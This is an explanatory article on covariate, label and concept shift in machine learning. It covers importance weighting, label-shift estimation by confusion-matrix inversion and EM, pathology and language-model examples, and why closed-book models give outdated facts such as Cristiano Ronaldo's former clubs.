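# Covariate, label and concept shift, and why language models give outdated facts with confidence

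## What does it mean for a model's data to shift?

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data a machine-learning model was trained on and that of the data people later use it on. For example, a spam filter trained on last year's mail sorts this year's, and a program trained on X-rays from one hospital's machines reads X-rays from another hospital. Some shift affects nearly every model in use, and it is a common reason why models do worse in use than in testing. Researchers classify shifts by what has changed: the inputs, the mix of answers, or the right answer to a given input. Many users have seen the effects of shift in language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model trained on older web text may name a footballer's former club as his current one, with no sign of doubt.

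### Training on one distribution, use on another

Most of the theory starts from pairs. The input is x and the right answer is y: a photograph and the word "cat", a list of symptoms and a diagnosis, an English sentence and its French translation. A probability distribution p(x, y) describes how often each pair turns up in the setting that supplies the training data. Developers never have p itself, only a finite sample of n pairs from it. The usual recipe, which Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, sets out, is to choose a loss function ℓ that measures how far a prediction lies from the right answer, and then to adjust the model's parameters θ until the average loss over the sample is as small as possible:

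empirical risk = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The empirical risk is an estimate of the expected risk, the average loss over all of p, which nobody can compute. With a large sample, it usually predicts the loss on future examples well, provided that they also come from p. If they come from another distribution q(x, y), a low loss under p does not guarantee a low loss under q.

The standard test of a model does not detect such a shift. Developers shuffle their examples, train on perhaps 80% of them and test on the rest. Because of the shuffling, both parts come from the same distribution. The loss on the test part is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data only if the new data come from that distribution too, a condition that Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) stress in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*. Neither part is sampled from q, so the score can be excellent however far q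 is from p.

Thomas and his co-authors recall an early case. In a handwriting-recognition competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, Census workers had written the training examples and high-school students had written the official test examples. Some systems made errors on fewer than 1% of held-out examples from the Census workers but did substantially worse on the students' writing. Yann LeCun later redivided the data to make MNIST, which became a standard benchmark. He matched the training and test distributions by including both groups of writers in each set, without putting any one person's writing in both sets. He could do this only because he already had the students' writing. The same fix wouldn't work for next year's data, because no one has a sample of it yet.

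What developers can do is split by date, training on everything before some day and testing on what came after. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *SEROA*, compared the two methods on classifiers that infer the type of service, such as video or messaging, behind encrypted network traffic. Strong results on a random split did not carry over to a split by time. Applications and protocols change, and a classifier can come to rely on patterns peculiar to the weeks in which someone recorded the traffic. A random split puts those same weeks on both sides, so the shortcut works in the test as well. None of this makes random splits a mistake. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of the field, *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026)

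 warns that they can give optimistic estimates and represent real use poorly, but also concludes that no single way of splitting is right for every purpose. A random split answers the question of whether the model has learned p.

### Two ways to write the same distribution

To describe what has shifted, it helps to break the joint distribution into factors. The rules of probability allow two ways of doing so:

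p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y ∣ x) = p(y) · p(x ∣ y)

In the first version, p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y ∣ x) is how likely each answer is for a given input. In the second, p(y) is how common each answer is, and p(x ∣ y) is how likely each input is among cases with that answer.

Take a clinic with 100 patients, of whom 20 have flu. Sixteen of those 20 have a cough, and so do 8 of the other 80. Counting from the inputs, 24 patients in 100 cough and 16 of those 24 have flu, so the share with both is 0.24 × 0.667 = 0.16. Counting from the answers, 20 in 100 have flu and 16 of those 20 cough, which gives 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 again. The two versions always agree. They differ in which factor a change in the world leaves alone, and that is how the three shifts get their definitions:

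| Shift | In training | In use | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(x) p(y ∣ x) | q(x) p(y ∣ x) | the inputs | the answer to a given input |
| Label shift | p(y) p(x ∣ y) | q(y) p(x ∣ y) | the mix of answers | the inputs that go with each answer |
| Concept shift | p(x) p(y ∣ x) | p(x) q(y ∣ x) | the answer to a given input | the inputs |

"Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates covariate shift with a vision model that learned from daytime images and runs at night. The pictures are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian hasn't changed. A wave of flu at the clinic is label shift, as long as the illness produces the same symptoms as before. A change in the criteria for a diagnosis is concept shift, because the same symptoms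 can then call for a different answer.

The definitions are restrictive because developers can't correct for a shift without some assumption about how q relates to p. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with an absurd case in which, from tomorrow, every cat counts as a dog and every dog as a cat, while the photographs stay the same. Someone with only the new photographs, and no new labels, couldn't tell that anything had changed. Covariate shift and label shift each supply an assumption, since half of the old distribution stays the same. Under covariate shift, for instance, developers can reweight the training examples by how much likelier each input has become. Concept shift changes p(y ∣ x), which is what a classifier estimates, and so leaves developers much less to work with.

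Real changes do not always fit one row of the table. A hospital may take in older patients, see more of one disease and adopt new diagnostic criteria, all in the same year. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) follows an established taxonomy with a fourth class, "other shift", for changes that fit none of the definitions. A single change can also fit two of them. If every photograph shows either an unmistakable cat or an unmistakable dog, a rise in the number of dogs changes both the mix of answers and the mix of inputs, but the correct answer for each photograph stays the same. The flu wave is different because a cough can have several causes. When flu is more common, a coughing patient is more likely to have it, so p(y ∣ x) changes even though the illness is the same.

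### Different names for the same shifts

Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Label shift is also called "prior probability shift", because statisticians call p(y) the prior, and Tasche lists "global drift" as another synonym. Researchers who work with data streams, where examples arrive one after another, usually say "drift". In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), "concept drift" means what the table calls concept shift. *CaDrift* (2026) uses "concept drift" for any change in the data over time, and calls a change in p(y ∣ x) "real" drift and covariate shift "virtual" drift. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) also counts changes in the mix of answers as "virtual" drift. Engineers who monitor working systems often use the looser term "data drift", usually for a change in whatever data is coming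 in.

Some sources disagree about more than names. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) defines label shift as a change in p(y) with p(y ∣ x) held constant, whereas the standard definition holds p(x ∣ y) constant. The flu wave would not count as label shift under the paper's definition. Sources also classify the same example differently. *Dive into Deep Learning* treats regional words for soft drinks, such as "soda" and "pop", as concept shift, while Wong's course notes *Distribution shift* (2022) treat them as covariate shift. Both can be right, because the class of a shift depends on what one calls x and y. If the word is the answer a model should produce, the right answer differs by region, which is concept shift. If the word is part of the text a model reads, the inputs differ, which is covariate shift. The factor a source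 holds constant is a better guide to the kind of shift than the name it uses.

Wong also treats change over time as a separate property that can accompany any of the three shifts. The passage of time is a cause of shift, whereas the table describes effects.

### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input x is a stretch of text, and its answer y is the token that comes next. For every x, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. To write a sentence, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Training needs no human labels at this stage, because each position in a document supplies both x, the text so far, and y, the token that follows.

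The loss for one such pair is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed:

log loss = −log p_θ(y ∣ x)

With natural logarithms, the log loss is 0.11 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 when it gives 0.5, and 4.61 when it gives 0.01. Confident misses therefore produce a large loss, and more confidence does not always lower the average. Suppose that "The match ended in a" occurs 100 times in the training text, followed 70 times by "draw" and 30 times by "defeat". A model that gives "draw" a probability of 0.9 and "defeat" 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76. Giving each word 0.5 lowers the average to 0.69, and the minimum, 0.61, comes at exactly 0.7 and 0.3. Log loss thus pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text, which reflect the truth only so far as people wrote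 true things.

A language model learns facts during training. It can give "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is" only if its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, somehow encode the fact. The weights contain no list of facts with an entry for France that an editor could correct. Researchers have nevertheless proposed using language models as stores of knowledge, and *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens to such a store when the facts change. The models in that paper fill a gap in a sentence instead of always predicting the next token, but their training also makes the words that really occurred as probable as possible.

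A model answers closed-book when it relies on its weights alone, without a search engine or documents in the prompt. Barring a lucky guess, its answer can be no newer than its training text. Developers usually publish a reported cutoff, the date up to which they say the training data run. The model's knowledge of a particular source may match an earlier version of that source, and researchers call the date of that version the effective cutoff. People keep using the model after the reported cutoff. Thomas and colleagues note that much of the training text dates from years before training begins, while the text the model handles in use often comes from after the cutoff. Here p describes text written in the past, and q describes what people ask today.

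Whether an outdated answer does harm depends partly on how sure the model seems. Confidence can mean the probability that the model computes for its answer, or a statement in the answer itself, such as "I am 80% sure". Calibration is the agreement between confidence, in either sense, and how often the answers are right:

- Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, 80 are right: the model is well calibrated on these questions.
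- Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, 50 are right: the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. One wrong answer at 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, since a well-calibrated model gets about one in five of its answers at that confidence wrong.

### A sentence whose ending changes

"Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ..." is a convenient test case because its correct ending changes over time. Dhingra and colleagues use it to illustrate TempLAMA, their collection of fill-in-the-blank sentences whose answers vary by year. The answer is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019.

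| Years | Right ending |
|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | Sporting CP |
| 2003–2009 | Manchester United |
| 2009–2018 | Real Madrid |
| 2018–2021 | Juventus |
| 2021–2022 | Manchester United |
| 2023 to the present (December 2026) | Al Nassr |

The Saudi club Al Nassr announced on 30 December 2022 that it had signed Cristiano Ronaldo, according to DW's *Saudi football club Al Nassr signs Cristiano Ronaldo* (2022). He was still at the club on 5 December 2026, when The National's *SPL* (2026) reported his 988th goal, in a win over Al Qadsiah.

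"Real Madrid" is therefore an outdated answer in December 2026, though it was right for nine years. "Barcelona" would be a plain error, because Ronaldo never played there. An outdated answer can also become correct again, as "Manchester United" did after a gap of twelve years. The current answer, "Al Nassr", may become outdated too, since Ronaldo's present contract, covered in The National's *Cristiano Ronaldo signs Al Nassr contract extension* (2025), runs until the summer of 2027.

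## What goes wrong when only the inputs change?

In covariate shift, only the inputs change, as when twice as many people ask about Cristiano Ronaldo's club the day after a match. Researchers usually trace the standard treatment to the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira, whose *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) gives some training examples more weight than others.

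Such a shift can raise a model's error rate even though the model has become no worse at any single input. Suppose a company's classifier decides whether a customer's message is a complaint. It errs on 5% of messages in formal language and on 20% of those in slang. In the training data 90% of messages are formal, but once the company opens a chat service only 40% are:

error on the training distribution = 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%

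error in use = 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%

If formal messages had become more common instead, the error rate would have fallen. Wong calls a change like this a subpopulation shift, because the groups are the same and only their proportions differ. In a domain shift, the model receives a kind of input that was not in its training data, such as paintings after training only on photographs.

### Correcting with importance weights

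Under covariate shift, developers can estimate the loss in use without a single label from use. The derivation takes four steps, with sums over all pairs of x and y:

1. The expected loss in use is E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x, y) · ℓ(x, y).
2. Covariate shift leaves p(y ∣ x) unchanged, so q(x, y) = q(x) · p(y ∣ x), and E_q[ℓ] = Σ q(x) · p(y ∣ x) · ℓ(x, y).
3. Multiplying and dividing by p(x) gives E_q[ℓ] = Σ (q(x)/p(x)) · p(x) · p(y ∣ x) · ℓ(x, y).
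4. Since p(x) · p(y ∣ x) = p(x, y), the sum is now an average over the training distribution: E_q[ℓ] = E_p[(q(x)/p(x)) · ℓ].

The ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight. A formal message has a weight of 0.40/0.90 ≈ 0.44, and a slang message has a weight of 0.60/0.10 = 6. Among 1,000 labelled messages from the training distribution, the classifier mislabels 45 of the 900 formal messages and 20 of the 100 slang messages. The weighted error count is 45 × 0.44 + 20 × 6 ≈ 140, or 14% of 1,000, which is the error rate in use.

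The same weights can go into training. Instead of the ordinary empirical risk, developers then minimise

weighted empirical risk = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

so that a mistake on a slang message costs 13.5 times as much as one on a formal message.

For real texts or images, nobody knows p(x) or q(x). *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that needs only their ratio. Developers pool equal numbers of inputs from training and from use, and train a second classifier to predict each input's source. If c(x) is the probability it gives to "use", then c(x) = q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and the odds c(x)/(1 − c(x)) equal q(x)/p(x). With 1,000 messages from each source, the pool contains 700 slang messages, 600 of them from use. The odds for a slang message are 600 to 100, so its weight is again 6.

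The second classifier can also be used to detect shift. If it does no better than guessing, it has found none. Kimura, Nakamura and Saito (2021) tried this in *SHIFT15M*, using image data from 2010 to 2020 from a fashion website. Their classifier had trouble telling 2010 from the years just after it, but did better as the gap widened. This is good evidence that the inputs changed with fashion, but it doesn't show whether the change would hurt any particular model. The trade-off is that the more easily a classifier separates the two sources, the more extreme the weights become.

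### What the weights cost

Extreme weights make the estimate depend on few examples. In the message example, the 100 slang messages carry 60% of the total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, which Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, study as a fraction of n. As a number of examples, it is

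effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the 1,000 messages, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 900 × 0.198 + 100 × 36 = 3,778. The effective sample size is 1,000,000/3,778, or about 265. A weighted average over the messages is therefore roughly as reliable as an average over 265 labelled messages from the chat service itself. This is a rule of thumb, and the exact figure depends on the quantity being averaged. Maia Polo and Vicente also restate a known bound on how far the loss in use can exceed the weighted training loss. The bound grows with one over the square root of the effective fraction, which is 0.265 here, so it is 1.9 times as wide as it would be with no shift.

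Irrelevant features make this worse. Suppose that phones sent half of the training messages but 90% of the messages in use, and that the device is unrelated to whether a message is a complaint or contains slang. If developers compute the weights from language and device together, the effective sample size drops from 265 to 161 without any benefit. Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding features can never raise the effective fraction of the full distribution. An image has thousands of pixels, many of them irrelevant in the same way, so weights for raw images can be nearly useless.

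Developers often settle for softer weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest a cap on their size, and Kimura and colleagues list the option of raising each weight to a power α between 0 and 1. For the 1,000 messages, with the weighted errors divided by the sum of the weights, this gives:

| α | Weight of a formal message | Weight of a slang message | Effective sample size | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
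| 0 (no correction) | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2.45 | 714 | 9.3% |
| 1 (full correction) | 0.44 | 6 | 265 | 14% |

At α = 0.5 the estimate is steadier, but it is steady around the wrong number, since the true error is 14%.

### When the shift does harm

Covariate shift would cause no errors in a model that had learned the right answer to every input. Real models fall short of this in several ways, and importance weights help with only some of them.

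**The model is too simple.** Suppose a program has to decide what "sick" means in a message. Formal writers mean "ill", slang writers mean "great", and the word is equally common in both kinds of message. If the program looks only at this word, it must give the same answer every time. Ordinary training picks "ill", which is right for 90% of the training messages but wrong for 60% of the messages in use. With weights, the training messages count as 400 for "ill" and 600 for "great", so the program picks "great" and is wrong for 40% of the messages in use. Weighting helps here because the program can't be right about both kinds of message, and the weights make it get the less common kind in use wrong.

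A program that reads the whole message can get both meanings right without weights. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) recall a similar result from Shimodaira, who showed that if the family of models contains the correct one, ordinary unweighted fitting is the best choice as the sample grows.

The weights in this example have to be computed from whole messages. The word "sick" is as common in use as in training, so weighting by that word alone gives it a weight of 1 and corrects nothing. But the chance that it means "ill" has fallen from 90% to 40%, so discarding the rest of the message turns a covariate shift into a change in p(y ∣ x). Tasche proves that, in general, a reduced input is guaranteed to preserve covariate shift only if it keeps all the information about the answer that the full input carried. Using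 fewer features is the obvious way to increase a small effective sample size, but this result limits which features we can drop. Here we can safely drop the device but not the context of "sick".

**The region was thinly sampled.** A flexible model can still do badly on slang if it has seen only 100 examples. Giving those examples more weight also amplifies any accidents in them, such as an unusual run of complaints about one product, and adds no new information about slang. The better remedy is to label more slang messages, if the company can afford to.

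**The region has no training support.** If q(x) is above zero where p(x) is zero, the ratio q(x)/p(x) is undefined, and step 3 of the derivation fails. Suppose one in ten messages in use is in a language absent from the training data, and the classifier has the same 14% error rate as before on the rest. The weighted training data can't be used to estimate the error on the messages in the new language. The overall error could be anywhere from 12.6%, if the classifier gets all of those messages right, to 22.6%, if it gets them all wrong.

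Zhang and colleagues advised a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it used university students as the healthy group. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet and many other differences unrelated to the disease. The data included no healthy older men, the people the test would have to clear. The advisers told the startup that conventional methods were unlikely to correct for this.

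### Do the weights still work in large neural networks?

The "sick" example suggests a problem for modern networks. Many are large enough to fit every training example, which leaves no training mistakes for weighting to move elsewhere. Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested this case in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* In one experiment, they trained an image network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 pictures of each. They reduced the loss for one class by factors of up to 256 and trained for 1,000 passes through the data (epochs). The loss weights strongly affected how many test pictures the network labeled as dogs early in training, but had no clear relation to that number by the end. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test picture, compared with 78% of networks that had the same loss weights but different random starting values.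 The 82% figure benefits somewhat from taking each model's label by majority vote over nine runs, but the weights clearly had little lasting effect.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provides theory for this result. The easiest case to picture is a straight boundary between two separable classes. With log loss, continued training pushes the boundary towards the position with the widest gap to the nearest examples on either side. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies in the same place do not move the widest gap.

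Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss function, not the size of the network. An example's margin, z, measures how firmly the model places it on the correct side of the boundary. For large margins, log loss is close to e^(−z). A weight of 6 then gives 6e^(−z) = e^(−(z − 1.79)), which has the same effect as moving the example 1.79 closer to the boundary. Margins keep growing during training, so this shift eventually becomes negligible. If the loss falls like 1/z instead, the weighted loss is 6/z, as if the example had one-sixth of its margin, and that effect does not fade. In experiments on photographs, a loss of this second kind beat weighted log loss by as much as 9% in test accuracy. In the setting they analysed mathematically, the best weights were roughly the cubes of the ordinary ones, so developers can no longer use the simple identity to choose the weights.

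Weighting can still be useful despite these results. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, restored part of its effect. Stopping training early also helps. When they fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise paraphrases, its behaviour under extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas people normally fine-tune it for three or four. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), supported their doubts about weighting. Both studies tested class weights, which are used for label shift, but the theoretical argument applies to any fixed positive weights on the training examples. The argument does not affect the use of weights to measure a finished model's error on held-out data, because the derivation above does not depend on how the model was trained.

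More recent evidence suggests that good features can matter more than weights. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, first train a network to compress each input while keeping what predicts the answer, and then compute weights from the compressed version. They tested the method on photographs of ten kinds of object from four sources, training on three sources and testing on the fourth. With Amazon's product photographs as the test source, the results were:

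| Starting point of the network | Ordinary training | Weights on learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Random values | 59.2% | 76.6% |
| Pretrained on a large image collection | 95.8% | 85.9% |

Weighting added 17 points for a network trained from scratch. Pretraining without weighting added 37, and combining it with the weighted method made the results worse. With pretrained networks, ordinary training did better than the weighted method on three of the four test sources. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the photographs are not a clean test of covariate shift, but developers now usually start from a pretrained network, so the second row is more relevant.

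### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

Hospitals provide one of the best-studied cases. *WILDS* (2020), a set of benchmarks for shifts that occur in practice, includes a task on microscope images of lymph nodes from people whose breast cancer may have spread. The input is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels, and the answer is whether it shows tumour tissue. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives the sizes of the data sets:

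| Use | Patches | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 | 30 slides from three hospitals |
| Test at the same hospitals | 33,560 | the same 30 slides |
| Test at a new hospital | 85,054 | 10 slides from a hospital absent from training |

The more than 300,000 patches come from only three hospitals, so the sample size for learning how hospitals differ is three. Tumour and normal patches are equally common in each set, so a change in their proportions cannot explain a lower score at the new hospital.

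Laboratories stain tissue before they photograph it, and *WILDS* cites earlier work suggesting that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals in similar data. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes sample images from one Dutch hospital as markedly more purple than those from another in the same collection. The colour has no bearing on whether the cells are cancerous, so this is close to a textbook covariate shift. However, importance weights are little help if no training hospital produced that shade of purple. A developer can hope that a model trained on images from several hospitals learns to ignore colour.

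The problem persists in pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tissue images and then adapted to particular tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) evaluated ten of them and found that their robustness varied widely. A later benchmark, PathoROB, covers 34 medical centres. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains that it tests whether a model represents images of the same tissue as similar, whichever centre they came from. A fragile model instead groups images by centre, even if the tissue differs.

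*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that PathoROB found persistent sensitivity to such differences across 20 foundation models. It also cites a controlled study in which researchers scanned the same slides on different devices. The models ranked cases about as well on every scanner, but their calibration changed with the scanner. Checking only the ranking would have missed this change, which matters to a doctor who relies on a figure such as "90% likely to be a tumour". Larger models were not reliably more robust. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on matched images of the same tissue under several stains and scanners, so that it learns to represent them alike. This requires repeated images of the same slides but no diagnoses.

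### Slang, dialect and new names

The same problem arises in language systems whenever people's writing differs from the training text. Michel helped to build a test set of social media posts for translation systems trained mostly on news and parliamentary proceedings, and says such posts were hard for the leading systems of the time. He also recalls a case from 2017 in which a system translated "good morning" as "attack them" because of a difference in dialect. The meaning of the greeting had not changed, but the system had been trained on other ways of writing.

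Today's large language models train on a far wider range of text, including social media, so ordinary slang is less likely to fall outside the support of their training data. Identifying what does fall outside is harder, because almost any long prompt is a sequence of words that appears in no training document, yet models answer many such prompts well by using patterns from other text. A new slang word may cause little trouble if the rest of the sentence makes its meaning clear.

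A new name poses a different problem. If a footballer makes his debut after the last training document was written, no pattern in the older text determines his club, so reweighting that text cannot supply it. A closed-book model can still continue "He plays for", and because it has seen many sentences of that form about other players, it may well rank some club's name as the most likely continuation.

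Ronaldo's case looks quite different from this one. The training text contains many mentions of him and his clubs, so a model that names his former club is answering a familiar question, unless the date counts as part of the input.

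## What goes wrong when only the mix of answers changes?

A flu wave causes label shift, in which p(y) moves to q(y) while p(x ∣ y) stays fixed. This changes p(y ∣ x), so the importance weights for covariate shift, which assume p(y ∣ x) stays the same, no longer apply. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August on a year of chest X-rays, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. The clinic wants to know how many of them really have pneumonia and whether the detector's probabilities are still accurate, but it has no new diagnoses.

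### Predicting a cause from its effect

Whether p(x ∣ y) is likely to stay fixed depends on whether y causes x. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that the mechanism by which a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. For example, flu makes people cough in the same way whether 1% or 20% of a town has it.

In causal prediction, a model predicts an effect y from its cause x. The mechanism is p(y ∣ x), and a change in the inputs gives no reason to expect it to change, so covariate shift is the natural assumption. Schölkopf and his co-authors give the example of using a genetic sequence to predict how cells will splice it. Sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery may be much the same.

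In anticausal prediction, a model predicts a cause from its effect. Diagnosis is anticausal because diseases cause symptoms. Reading handwriting is too, because a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In these cases the causal mechanism is p(x ∣ y), and label shift is the natural assumption.

The causal argument is a reason to expect label shift, but it doesn't guarantee it. Lipton and colleagues point out that if an unobserved factor affects both x and y, neither assumption holds exactly. For example, if an outbreak mainly affects older people, and their symptoms differ from those of younger people, the typical symptoms change along with the number of patients.

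Developers can also create label shift themselves. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) mentions studies that recruit equal numbers of sick and healthy people. A model trained on such data starts from a disease rate of 50%, even if only 1% of the people it is later used on are sick.

### The same test result with a different meaning

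Suppose a test detects 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't (its false positive rate). For 1,000 people, the results depend on the prevalence, the share who have the disease:

| | 1% prevalence | 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 10 | 200 |
| Correct positive results | 9 | 180 |
| False positive results | 99 | 80 |
| Chance that a positive result is right | 8% | 69% |
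| Chance that a negative result is right | 99.9% | 97.3% |

The disease and the test are the same in both columns. A positive result means something different because, by Bayes' rule, p(y ∣ x) = p(x ∣ y) · p(y)/p(x), and p(y) has gone up.

The overall error rate would not reveal the change, because the test is wrong about 100 people in 1,000 at either prevalence. But a positive result has gone from probably wrong to probably right. A model trained at 1% prevalence will still report an 8% chance of disease after a positive result during the outbreak, so if doctors treat only patients whose reported chance is above 50%, they will treat nobody.

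### Correcting the probabilities

If developers know the new mix of answers, they can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it. The derivation uses Bayes' rule twice:

1. In training, p(x ∣ y) = p(y ∣ x) · p(x)/p(y).
2. In use, q(x ∣ y) = q(y ∣ x) · q(x)/q(y).
3. Label shift makes the two left-hand sides equal, so q(y ∣ x) = p(y ∣ x) · (q(y)/p(y)) · (p(x)/q(x)).
4. For a given input, p(x)/q(x) is the same for every answer. We can drop it and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

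q(y ∣ x) ∝ p(y ∣ x) · q(y)/p(y)

For a positive test result, "sick" gets 0.083 × (0.20/0.01) = 1.67 and "healthy" gets 0.917 × (0.80/0.99) = 0.74. The corrected chance of disease is 1.67/(1.67 + 0.74), or 69%, as in the table.

Developers who prefer to retrain can also use the ratio q(y)/p(y) as the importance weight under label shift. It has only one value per answer, so it is much easier to estimate than a weight for every possible image. *Dive into Deep Learning* therefore often favours label-shift methods when the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift hold, as with the unmistakable cats and dogs.

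### Estimating the new mix without new labels

Usually nobody knows q(y). In the outbreak, 26% of people test positive, but that isn't the prevalence, because some results are false. Two methods recover the prevalence from the model's outputs on unlabelled cases.

**Inverting the confusion matrix.** If π is the prevalence, the positive results come from the two groups as follows:

positive rate = 0.90 · π + 0.10 · (1 − π)

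Solving for π gives

π = (positive rate − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80 = 20%

Epidemiologists had a version of this method by 1966. With more than two answers, developers use a confusion matrix, a table of how often each prediction goes with each true answer, and solve one equation per answer. Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the truth as the samples grow if three conditions hold. The distribution p(x ∣ y) must stay the same, every answer that occurs in use must also occur in training, and the matrix must be invertible, which rules out a classifier that can't tell some of the answers apart. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, as long as developers can measure its error rates on labelled examples from the training distribution.

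A weak classifier makes the estimate very noisy, because the formula divides any error in the positive rate by the small gap between sensitivity and false positive rate. With 1,000 people and known error rates, the estimate of 20% has a margin of about 3 percentage points either way. If the sensitivity were 55% and the false positive rate 45%, the margin would be 31 points. The formula can also give a negative prevalence, which happens in the first example when fewer than 10% of people test positive. Developers then usually set the estimate to zero.

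The correction matters most for rare answers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes this point about language models that flag posts that break a platform's rules. Suppose 0.1% of posts break a rule, and the model catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless posts. The model then flags about 1.1% of all posts, eleven times the share that break the rule.

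**Expectation-maximisation (EM).** Saerens and his co-authors use the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no predictions. Their method starts with the training mix as a guess for q(y) and repeats two steps:

1. Correct the probabilities for every new case with the formula above, using the current guess.
2. Average the corrected probabilities over all the new cases, and take the result as the next guess.

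In the outbreak, the estimated prevalence starts at 1%, rises to 2%, 5%, 8%, 12% and 16% over the next five rounds, and eventually settles at 20%. At 20%, the average of the corrected probabilities equals the prevalence used to compute them. Each round makes the observed inputs more probable under the estimated mix, until no small change to the mix would make them more probable still.

Saerens and colleagues tried both methods on three medical data sets. They trained small neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes, and tested them on data in which one class made up only 20%:

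| Data set | Share estimated by EM | Share estimated by inversion | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy after EM | Accuracy with the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| Breast cancer | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

For diabetes and liver disorders, EM recovered most of the accuracy that knowing the true share would have given. The breast cancer network had less room to improve because it already classified most cases correctly.

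A larger comparison also favours EM. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, trained classifiers to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews and then changed the share of positive ones. When that share differed by about 50 percentage points between training and use, simple counting was wrong by 17 points on average, inversion by 9 and EM by less than 3. Inversion's largest errors came when one kind of review made up only 2% of the training set, too few to measure the classifier's error rates reliably.

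EM has a stricter requirement, though, because it assumes the classifier's probabilities are accurate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) still counts both approaches as the state of the art, but notes that EM is only sure to find the true mix if the classifier is fully calibrated. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) recommends recalibrating the classifier first, with a separate adjustment for each answer.

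It also helps to check first whether the mix has changed, because correcting for a shift that hasn't happened can slightly lower accuracy. In a test by Saerens and colleagues with no shift, the EM correction lowered it from 87.0% to 86.9%. They suggest testing whether the new mix explains the inputs significantly better than the old one, and correcting only if it does.

### When the symptoms change as well

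Both methods can go badly wrong if p(x ∣ y) changes too. Suppose the prevalence stays at 1%, but a harmless cold doubles the test's false positive rate to 20%. Of 1,000 people, 9 sick and 198 healthy ones now test positive, a rate of 20.7%. Inversion with the old error rates gives (0.207 − 0.10)/0.80, or a prevalence of 13%. EM arrives at the same figure, because with only two possible test results it has no other information to use. The effect on a patient with a positive result is worse:

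| | Chance of disease after a positive result |
|---|---|
| Truth | 4% |
| Model without correction | 8% |
| Model after correction | 58% |

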